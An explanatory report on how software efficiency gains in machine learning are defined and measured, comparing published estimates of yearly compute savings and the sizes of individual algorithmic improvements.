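# How large and how frequent software efficiency gains in machine learning are, and what they do to the pace of AI progress

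## What counts as a software efficiency gain?

Software efficiency gains in machine learning are improvements in algorithms, training data and training methods that let developers reach a given level of AI performance with less computing power. They are one of several sources of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names computing power ("compute"), algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs that drive the frontier of the field. The pace of efficiency gains affects how soon developers with smaller budgets can achieve a new capability, and whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing training runs, and their results depend heavily on how they set up the comparison.

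### Training compute and the scaling curve

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training program tunes on examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this tuning takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train.

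More training compute brings better performance, and it does so smoothly. The usual yardstick for language models is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. A scaling curve shows the lowest loss that each amount of compute can buy, for one fixed way of training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a family of small language models of current design and fitted this curve:

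L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The formula gives a loss of about 4.16 at 10^17 FLOP and about 4.02 at twice that compute. Each doubling of compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.9 by about 6%.

### The compute multiplier and effective compute

A software improvement shifts the scaling curve to the left. Suppose method A reaches some level of performance with compute C, and method B reaches the same level with C/f. Then f is the compute multiplier of B over A. If B needs half the compute, f is 2.

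Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the same quantity the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it from the other direction:

1. Train a model the old way with compute C and record its performance.
2. Train with the improvement, again with compute C, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to match that better performance.
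4. Divide C′ by C.

On the curve above, an improvement that lowers the loss at 10^17 FLOP from 4.16 to 4.02 has a multiplier of 2, because the old method would need 2 × 10^17 FLOP to reach 4.02. Both methods must be tuned to make the best use of their compute, since a badly tuned baseline inflates the multiplier.

Gundlach and colleagues write the multiplier as a function, f(C), because some improvements save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The two procedures agree exactly when f is the same at every scale, but otherwise they evaluate it at different points. If the old method's performance levels off below that of the new one, no amount of compute closes the gap and the multiplier has no finite value.

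Estimating how much extra compute would have been needed to achieve each improvement puts them all on one scale. Benchmark scores are harder to compare because benchmarks use different units, and equal increases on the same benchmark can represent different amounts of progress. For example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early OpenAI study of image classifiers, points out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%.

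Effective compute is training compute times the cumulative multiplier relative to a fixed older method. A developer with a budget of 10^25 FLOP who adopts a 2x improvement has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model should perform as if the developer had trained it the old way on twice the budget. If the developer then doubles the real budget and finds another independent 2x improvement, effective compute rises to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The economic model *GATE* (2025) measures software efficiency in effective FLOP per FLOP. It also notes that better software applies at once to every chip already in use, whereas better hardware arrives only with new chips.

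For Hernandez and Brown, "the old way" means the older models with more compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge compute budget, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a hypothetical example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A 2x efficiency gain would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Alternatively, the developer could still spend $10 million, get what $20 million used to buy, and solve about 46% of the tasks, if one interpolates between his figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both ways,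 as a fall in compute at fixed capability and as a rise in capability at fixed compute. Amodei thinks companies nearly always choose the better model over the saving.

Software progress is the fall in the compute needed for a given capability due to combined improvements in algorithms, data and training methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a rise in "algorithmic efficiency", defined as the inverse of the training compute that a capability requires. If the required compute falls to a tenth, efficiency rises tenfold.

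### Converting between rates

Papers report the speed of software progress in several equivalent forms. The halving time is the time it takes for the compute needed for a given capability to fall by half. Some papers call the same length of time the doubling time of effective compute. A halving time of T months means 12/T halvings a year, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/T). If the halving time is 8 months, the factor is 2^(12/8), or 2.83x a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 3.5 × 10^23 a year from now. In orders of magnitude (powers of ten), the same rate is log10(2.83), or 0.45 a year.

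| Halving time | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Natural-log rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41x | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 16 months | 1.68x | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 12 months | 2x | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 8 months | 2.83x | 0.45 | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 1.00 | 2.30 |

Readers often misread the last column. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts a 9-month halving time into a progress rate of 0.92 per year. That rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, which is 2.52x. Reading it as 92% growth would give 1.92x.

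Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the rates at which the two requirements fall add together. Ho and colleagues can therefore estimate separate halving times for parameters (T_N) and data (T_D) and combine them into a halving time for compute (T) with 1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. If the parameters needed for a given loss halved every 24 months and the data every 12, the compute would halve every 8.

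For the same reason, researchers compare multipliers on a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add. Four improvements of 1.2x make a little over 2x, which is easier to see from the logarithms than from the percentages. A 2x and a 5x improvement together make 10x, and the 2x accounts for 30% of that on the log scale. The midpoint between 2x and 50x on this scale is 10x, whereas their ordinary average is 26x. The log scale also fits the scaling curve, on which each doubling of compute cuts reducible loss by the same proportion, whatever the starting amount. Multiplying gains together assumes that the improvements do not interfere with one another. Hernandez and Brown warn that they may combine in ways that are hard to predict, so a product of separately measured multipliers is a guess until someone tests the improvements together.

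### Four gains that people run together

Algorithmic improvements change the network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) or another part of the training recipe. The best-known example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. A change to the recipe can be as simple as splitting the same compute differently between model size and training data.

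Better data also saves compute. Ho and colleagues cite filtering, pruning and training on textbook-quality examples as ways to get by with a much smaller dataset, which lowers D in the formula 6ND and so reduces compute. Data gains are harder to measure than algorithmic ones, however. Gundlach and colleagues note that datasets are hard to compare because loss depends on the text that researchers test on. Gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, are also hard to measure. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the training compute on record usually covers only the small model. The saving then looks large, but it does not help a developer go beyond what the large model could already do.

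Faster code makes the same chips do the same arithmetic in less time. FlashAttention, a way of organising one of the transformer's main calculations, saves time and energy and leaves the FLOP count unchanged, according to Gundlach and colleagues. On the definition above its multiplier is exactly 1, though the training run finishes sooner and costs less. The literature is not consistent here:

- Hernandez and Brown count FLOP and leave out better use of the chips, faster low-level code and lower-precision arithmetic.
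- Ho and colleagues list FlashAttention and software frameworks among algorithmic improvements, although a model fitted to parameters and data has no direct way to register a saving in time alone.
- Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), say that their estimate captures improvements in the chip makers' software libraries, which Hernandez and Brown's might miss.
- Amodei includes more efficient running on the hardware in his "compute multiplier", and adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect on the curve.
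- *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) separates more sophisticated models from more efficient implementation of the same models, and treats the latter as making capital more productive.

The difference matters most when efficiency is measured in money. Hernandez and Brown compared the FLOP needed to reach a given level of image recognition performance with the dollar cost of reaching the same level in a public contest. The dollar cost fell many times further because it also reflected better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware.

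Finally, cheaper inference lowers the cost of running a finished model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) includes both training and inference in its definition of algorithmic efficiency, but studies only training. Hernandez and Brown also focused on training, because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what it costs to run them. Training and inference efficiency often improve together, but a developer can trade one for the other by "overtraining" a small model, which means training it far longer than is optimal for its size so that it is cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a tradeoff of roughly ten times less inference compute for ten to a hundred times more training compute. Users then see a lower price even though training has become less efficient. Prices also reflect hardware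 and commercial decisions, so a falling price for a fixed capability is weak evidence about training efficiency.

### "Algorithmic progress" as a remainder

Much of the literature uses "algorithmic progress" for everything that compute does not explain, because of how it is estimated. Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law that predicts loss from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, then multiply each number by a term that grows exponentially with the calendar year. They fit this equation to published models of known date, size and performance, and take the growth rate of the yearly terms as their estimate of algorithmic progress. The equation has no variable for data quality or tuning skill, so the estimate includes every improvement over the years other than increases in parameters and tokens.

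*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment on professionals who worked with language models, explicitly subtracts the part of the total productivity gain from newer models that training compute accounts for, and labels the rest algorithmic progress. The label therefore covers architecture, software optimisation and even users' own learning. The paper likens this to the Solow residual in economics, which is the growth in output left after accounting for growth in labour and capital. Such a residual is legitimate to measure, but it does not identify a cause. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the same problem with efficiency metrics in general, and adds that larger training runs may themselves cause some of the measured gain. Epoch AI's essay calls "algorithmic progress" probably a misnomer because much of it may be better data, so "software progress" is a safer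 name for the total.

### What one number leaves out

Some improvements matter mainly because they make training work at all. Gundlach and colleagues found that certain learning-rate schedules and normalisation methods (which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range) save only modest amounts of FLOP but make training more stable and reliable. Hernandez and Brown tried to train one efficient image classifier without batch normalisation, a normalisation method, and could not get it to learn. They suspected that a more careful setup would have worked, but without a successful run for comparison they could not calculate the efficiency gain. Their figures also cover only the final training run, so they leave out both the compute a technique saves by preventing failed attempts and the compute used in an automated search for better architectures.

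New abilities fit the measure poorly as well. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, makes it far more useful without making its earlier training more efficient. Hernandez and Brown argue that the largest gains may come before measurement can begin, because the first system to do something may owe its success to ideas that saved an enormous amount of compute, yet there is no older system to compare it with. Conversely, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that the compute needed to score 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best attainable score stays at 75%.

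The measured size of an efficiency gain can depend entirely on the choice of test. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, the techniques behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, have an enormous multiplier on instruction following and none on many standard language benchmarks. Smaller decisions also affect the measurement. Hernandez and Brown set their target at the final accuracy of AlexNet, the landmark image classifier of 2012, after 90 passes through the data. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of that accuracy after 62 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain since 2012 would have been about a third smaller. A smoother learning-rate schedule for the newer models often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing their final performance.

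## How fast has efficiency improved each year?

Most published estimates of efficiency gains in language models fall between 3x and 20x a year. Their error bars together range from about 1.1x to 300x, according to a 2026 survey by Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter. Nearly all the estimates use data on existing models, including each model's release date, a measure of its performance and at least a rough figure for its training compute. Researchers calculate a yearly rate from these data either by tracking how the least compute needed to reach a fixed capability changes over time, or by fitting a scaling law that includes a term for time.

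### The least compute that reaches a fixed level

1. Choose a level of performance, such as a score of 40 on some benchmark.
2. List the models that reach it, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Go through the list in date order and keep only the models that used less compute than every earlier one.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for those models and fit a straight line.
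5. Read off the slope. A fall of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year is a yearly saving of 3.2x.

In an early study of image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source models from the years after AlexNet and found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. That averages 1.7x a year over seven years, with the compute required halving every 15 to 16 months. If AlexNet's training compute were counted only up to the earlier stopping point, the rate would still be 1.6x a year.

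This method needs no assumption about the shape of the scaling curve, but it gives a separate answer for every level of performance, and each answer depends on the few models near that level. Fitting a scaling law to all the models at once avoids having to pick a level. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the result as, in effect, an average over many levels, but warns that the fit needs a lot of data and assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

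### A scaling law with a term for time

Erdil and Besiroglu used this method in 2022 on about a hundred computer vision models. Epoch AI's summary of their work, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, reports that better algorithms contributed the equivalent of doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is a 2.5x gain per year, with an interval of 1.4x to 8x, which includes Hernandez and Brown's slower figure.

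Ho and colleagues did the same for language models. Their equation is

L = E + (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y0))

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the publication date and Y0 a reference year. The fit has to find the rest:

- E is the irreducible loss. Most versions of the fit set it to zero, because the data could not pin it down and the halving times hardly depended on it.
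- A and B set the size of the two avoidable errors, one from having a finite model and one from having finite data.
- α_param and β_data give the speed at which those errors shrink as the model or the dataset grows, with the method held fixed.
- α_year and β_year give the speed at which the same errors shrink with the calendar, at a fixed size of model and dataset.

One year of progress multiplies the data error by e^(−β_year), the same reduction as enlarging the dataset by a factor of e^(β_year/β_data). The yearly growth rate of "effective" data is therefore β_year/β_data, and the data needed to reach a given loss halves every (β_data/β_year) × ln 2 years. The same calculation gives a halving time for parameters, and the two halving times combine into one for compute. Since β_data is the divisor, a fit that underestimates the value of extra data will overestimate progress.

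Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models, from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. About 231 of these had all the data the equation needs. The loss figures come from three long-standing collections of test text: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. To stop a single paper from dominating, they used at most three models from each, which removed about 50 more. They then tried around 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted a model left out of the fit. Their preferred version lets A and B differ between the test texts but uses one set of exponents and rates for all of them. Its predictions account for about 91% of the variation in held-out results. Versions in which the scaling exponents drifted over time did almost as well, so the data give little basis for choosing between a uniform saving and one that depends on scale.

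The headline result is that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83x a year. Two versions of the paper support it with different numbers:

- In the preprint, the preferred equation gives 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract rounds this to 5 to 14 months. Pooling the ten best equations gives 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6).
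- In the version for the NeurIPS conference, the preferred equation gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, or 3.9x a year. Pooling the estimates from different equations gives 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5), and the conference abstract reports this pooled interval as "around 2 to 22 months".

The pooled interval is labelled 90% in the abstract and 95% in the body of the same paper. According to the survey in Epoch AI's newsletter, whose author also led the original study, the interval widened after an update to the data, and the economist Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code that changed little. Rounding matters a lot at the fast end, where a halving time of 2 months means 64x a year but 1.7 months means about 130x. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of rates that fast and report them for transparency.

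Readers who know only the preprint will therefore think the estimate is more certain than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6x a year, citing a 2024 study. That range is close to the preprint's interval, which converts to 1.8–6.3x, and far narrower than the pooled interval in the conference version.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace had changed by letting the rate of progress differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and they concluded that they had too little data to detect a modest change. They also dropped all transformers from the preprint's dataset, which left roughly half the models. The central estimate barely changed, to 8.8 months, but the interval widened to between −30.6 and 34.8 months, which includes the possibility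 that algorithms had got worse.

#### The 22,000x total

Much of the later literature quotes this study's estimate that algorithmic progress was worth about 22,000 times more compute. The dataset runs from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues start the total in 2014, the publication year of the earliest model whose training compute they know. Over the nine years to 2023, their pooled estimate of a 7.5-month halving time gives about 21,600x, which matches the quoted total, while a halving time of exactly eight months gives only about 11,600x. Counting all eleven years at 2.83x a year, the equivalent of an eight-month halving time, would give about 93,000x.

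Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000x gain as a ten-year figure, which implies 2.7x a year. The same gain implies 2.5x a year over eleven years, or 3.0x over nine. These differences are small compared with the error bars, but they matter when someone subtracts one total from another to see how much progress remains unexplained.

The 22,000x saving is also an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues did not observe a saving of even 10,000x between two actual models in their data. They point out that early researchers probably did not train language models with enough compute to make such a comparison possible.

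### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia text can be compared across years, but it leaves out much of what people now want from a model. Benchmarks capture more of that, though models reach the top scores within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. The paper can then compare models that never took the same benchmark, using other models that took several.

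With a capability score C for each model and its training compute F, the paper fits

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of everything else. To find k, the researchers compare models of different sizes within one family, where the developer used the same algorithms and data throughout. They have enough data for three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), each with four models. The average k is 0.168, which means that doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of capability. They then compute b for the most capable models at each date and find that it rose by 0.297 units a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

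The weak link is k. The LLaMA family on its own gives 5x a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4x and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x. Including each family's error bars, the range is 1x to 50x. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The paper also tries several other routes:

- Following the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they are the most capable, gives 9x a year, with estimates from 3x to 40x.
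- Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7x (1.1x to 6.5x) for the most capable models. This is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, and k takes credit for both.
- An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date together gives 20x (7x to 40x).
- Tracking the least compute within narrow bands of capability gives anything from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x.

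Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied the fixed-capability method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and estimated a separate annual rate at every fifth point of the index. The median rate was 16x a year. A weighted average on the log scale, with weights he chose by judgement, was 57x, which he rounds to 60x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a summary in December 2025.

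That average depends heavily on one threshold, a score of 45, where the slope was about 30,000x a year. This estimate uses six models that all appeared between February and September 2025. Removing the threshold while keeping Scher's other weights lowers the average from 57x to about 25x. Scher himself expected catch-up progress of 20x over the following year, not 60x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

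*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a statistical model to estimate a gain of 3x a year, with a 95% interval of 2x to 40x, according to the survey in Epoch AI's newsletter. The survey's own best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Unlike most of the studies the survey reviews, this guess is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training.

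| Estimate | Models | Method | Rate per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Least compute at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7x | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About 100 vision models | Scaling law with time term | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time term | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) |
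| Ho and colleagues, conference version, preferred equation | Same period | Scaling law with time term | 3.9x | 2.1x–12x (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version, pooled | Same period | Scaling law with time term | 3.0x | 1.4x–130x (90% or 95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Language models | Statistical model | 3x | 2x–40x (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | Most capable models at each date | Capability against compute, in two steps | 6x | 1x–50x (across families) |
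| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | Models in narrow bands of capability | Least compute at fixed capability | 10x | 2x–400x (across bands) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, regression | Models with known compute | Capability against compute and date | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Least compute at fixed capability | 16x (median), 57x (weighted) | 2x–30,000x (across thresholds) |
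| Epoch AI's survey | All of the language-model evidence | Judgement | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

Where a source gives a halving time, the yearly figures are conversions.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher separates catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after some model first reaches it. Progress at the frontier is the amount by which better methods raise the best attainable capability for a given growth in compute. Anyone worried about the spread of a dangerous capability needs the catch-up rate, while forecasts of self-accelerating research depend on progress at the frontier.

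There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than frontier progress. Followers can train on the leading model's outputs, know that the goal is reachable, and may have learned how the leader reached it. But Scher also notes that if extra compute improves frontier models very little, a better method for training them could be equivalent to an enormous amount of extra compute. He leaves open how strongly the returns to compute diminish on practical tasks. So his 16x to 60x does not refute Ho and colleagues' 3x, which describes pre-training loss over an earlier decade.

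Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, questioned the result in the comments on Scher's post. He first suspected that it was driven by two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still objected that, with slopes ranging from 2x to 30,000x, the method is very sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher replied that he isn't confident in any particular number either, but that most of the slopes are still well above the 3x he used to believe.

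They disagreed more about the method than about the near future. Shah took DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and predicted that a year later some model would match it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of nearly 13x. His 80% interval works out to about 4x to 63x. He added that a forecast about this index will tend to overstate what he would call catch-up progress.

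Small samples make these problems worse, because a line through three or four models can have almost any slope, especially if the models came out close together. In an extreme case, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year. But the fivefold gap mostly reflects differences between two companies, one of which happened to release its model first, rather than a month of software progress.

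Training compute is often unknown as well, and the gaps are not random. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's capability level, but it has no good compute estimate, so Scher's line for that level starts from Grok 3. If o1 needed less compute, as it may have, the line starts too high and falls too steeply. Shah expected missing proprietary models to usually bias estimates in the other direction, toward slower progress.

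Benchmarks can make later models look more efficient than they are, because developers may tune their models to a well-known test or its questions may leak into the training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks for this by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks on which a leading company had published a score and once from benchmarks on which none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the publicised set, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the paper's scale, that is equivalent to about one doubling of compute. A bias of that size would matter to a trend measured over a single year, but over several years it couldn't raise an estimate from 3x a year to 20x a year. The check can't detect a general improvement on everything that resembles a benchmark.

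The largest omission is post-training, which now produces much of the improvement in leading models. Ho and colleagues deliberately left it out. Benchmark studies capture some of its effect on scores, but developers rarely publish how much compute it took. Leaving that compute out of the estimate understates what the model used and overstates progress. Reasoning models also get part of their performance from extra computation at the time of use, which a comparison of training compute leaves out. The survey in Epoch AI's newsletter found only one yearly rate for post-training alone, the 3x in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If this were independent of a 3x gain in pre-training, the two would multiply to 9x. But Anthropic describes its figure as an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

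### Whitfill's objection

A more basic problem is that Ho and colleagues' equation makes software quality depend only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would rule out one company having better algorithms than another in the same year. Developers also choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are, for instance in small experiments. Quality and scale may therefore be correlated, and the fit can't separate their effects.

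Whitfill works this through for the data side alone, assuming a model large enough for its size not to limit performance and an irreducible loss of zero. Taking logarithms, the true relation is

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y0) − β × ε

The new term ε is the amount by which a developer's data efficiency differs from the average for that year. Nobody observes ε, so Ho and colleagues' regression leaves it out. If ε is unrelated to dataset size, the omission only adds noise. Otherwise, the estimate of β is wrong, and so is the rate of progress, β_year/β.

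Suppose two developers reach the same loss in the same year, but one uses a quarter of the data because its data are better. In the regression, the other developer's fourfold larger dataset appears to have had no effect on loss, which lowers β, the estimated value of data. Because datasets also grew over the years, a lower β means the regression attributes less of the fall in loss to data growth and more to the passage of time. Both errors raise the estimated rate of progress. If the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets, both errors reverse and the estimate is too low.

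Whitfill considers both cases plausible. Companies with strong data engineering may have both more data and better algorithms. But a company that is ahead because of better algorithms has less reason to spend on a huge dataset.

To see how much this could matter, he simulated data with a known rate of progress of 0.45 a year in log terms (1.57x), using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. The regression estimated 0.165 (1.18x) when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 0.93 (2.5x) when it was −0.5. He warns that these figures depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

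Experiments that vary the dataset and hold the method fixed avoid this bias, and they suggest that Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of progress is too high. These experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the true value is 0.37, their estimate of the log growth rate is too high by a factor of about nine, though only for data efficiency. Whitfill's text implies that they found a log growth rate of about 0.9 a year, or 2.5x. A ninth of that is 0.1, or 1.1x a year, which would be slower than Moore's law.

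However, selection bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Whitfill's model, the estimate of β tends towards β × (1 + s), where s is the change in hidden quality (ε) for each unit by which ln D exceeds its trend. Getting 0.04 instead of 0.37 requires s to be about −0.9. A developer with ten times more data than its contemporaries would then use each token almost eight times less effectively, which seems extreme. The same correlation would have inflated β_year. After correcting both numbers, the simplified model implies no progress in data efficiency unless datasets grew by less than about 12% a year, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts their average growth at 2.5x a year. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference between the two values of β to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, since the studies could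 differ for many other reasons.

The objection still makes Ho and colleagues' confidence intervals much less reassuring, because they assume that the equation is right. It also applies to almost every other estimate drawn from past models. The Rosetta Stone paper partly avoids the problem by measuring the value of compute within families of models that share a training recipe, but only twelve models can be used this way. Tracking the least compute used to reach a given capability has the problem too, as the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 shows. Whitfill suggests either running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using an outside event that changes how much compute developers use without changing how good their methods are.

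### Comparisons that need no fitted trend

A few direct comparisons help to judge which part of the range is believable. The survey in Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The compute that older GPT models would have needed to reach that score implies that efficiency improved 2–5x a year. This estimate relies on a single, popular benchmark.

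*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models at equal compute and finds gains of about 1–10x a year, with higher figures over longer periods. Comparing models from one developer avoids the differences between companies that worry Whitfill, but one company's progress may not be typical.

The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the claim that efficiency gains are exponential, but reports that nanochat, an open-source training project, matches GPT-2 at 1/600 of the training cost. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the cost fell by about 2.5x a year over roughly seven years. Part of that fall came from cheaper and faster hardware, so the gain from software was smaller.

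These comparisons are near the lower end of the benchmark estimates, as is Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year. Ho's best guess is higher, at 10x, because he tries to include post-training, though he says his guess might change from one day to the next. He is more confident that the rate is "several times per year", since different methods and kinds of evidence are all consistent with it. But after three years, a given capability would need 8 times less training compute at the bottom of his 80% interval and 125,000 times less at the top.

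## How large is a typical single improvement?

A severalfold yearly gain could come from one big discovery or dozens of tweaks. In the best-known description of the mix, Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every frontier AI company regularly finds many compute multipliers. He said most are small (about 1.2x), some are medium-sized (about 2x), and occasionally one is very large (about 10x). He guessed that software progress totals about 4x a year. Two medium multipliers or seven to eight small ones would produce that gain, while a single 10x multiplier would equal about 20 months of progress at that rate.

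Amodei's statement isn't backed by published data. He sees the internal results of a leading lab, but he doesn't name the improvements he has in mind or explain how Anthropic measured them. His essay also defends US export controls on chips, and the 4x rate helps him argue that the cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was an expected point on a trend rather than a breakthrough.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author admits to having no experience training language models, questions the 4x figure and suggests that Amodei may count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then writes better code that restores the 60%. Amodei might count the better code as a 1.5x multiplier. But overall, the company has more chips and uses them as efficiently as before,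 so multiplying the 1.5x by the growth in compute would overstate progress. The essay's own guess is that improvements to the core learning algorithm, beyond the transformer itself, have produced a total gain of roughly 10x since 2018.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measured single improvements by ablation, which means removing one component from a working system and seeing how much worse it gets. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and trained it on 20 tokens per parameter. For each test they replaced one component with an alternative, usually an older one, and tried at least three learning rates, which set how much each training step adjusts the parameters. They calculated each multiplier from the compute that the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions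 could reach.

| Change | What it affects | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | Stability of the numbers inside the network | 1.87x |
| SGD to AdamW | Rule that adjusts the parameters | 1.67x |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44x |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | Nonlinear function inside each layer | 1.17x |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | Formula for the normalisation | 1.09x |
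| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | How step size changes during training | Below 1.05x |
| Adam to AdamW | How the optimizer shrinks parameters | About 1x |

Five of the seven multipliers are below 1.5x, and none reaches 2x. The median is 1.17x, close to the size Amodei gives for a small improvement. The two largest changes account for over 60% of the total gain on a log scale.

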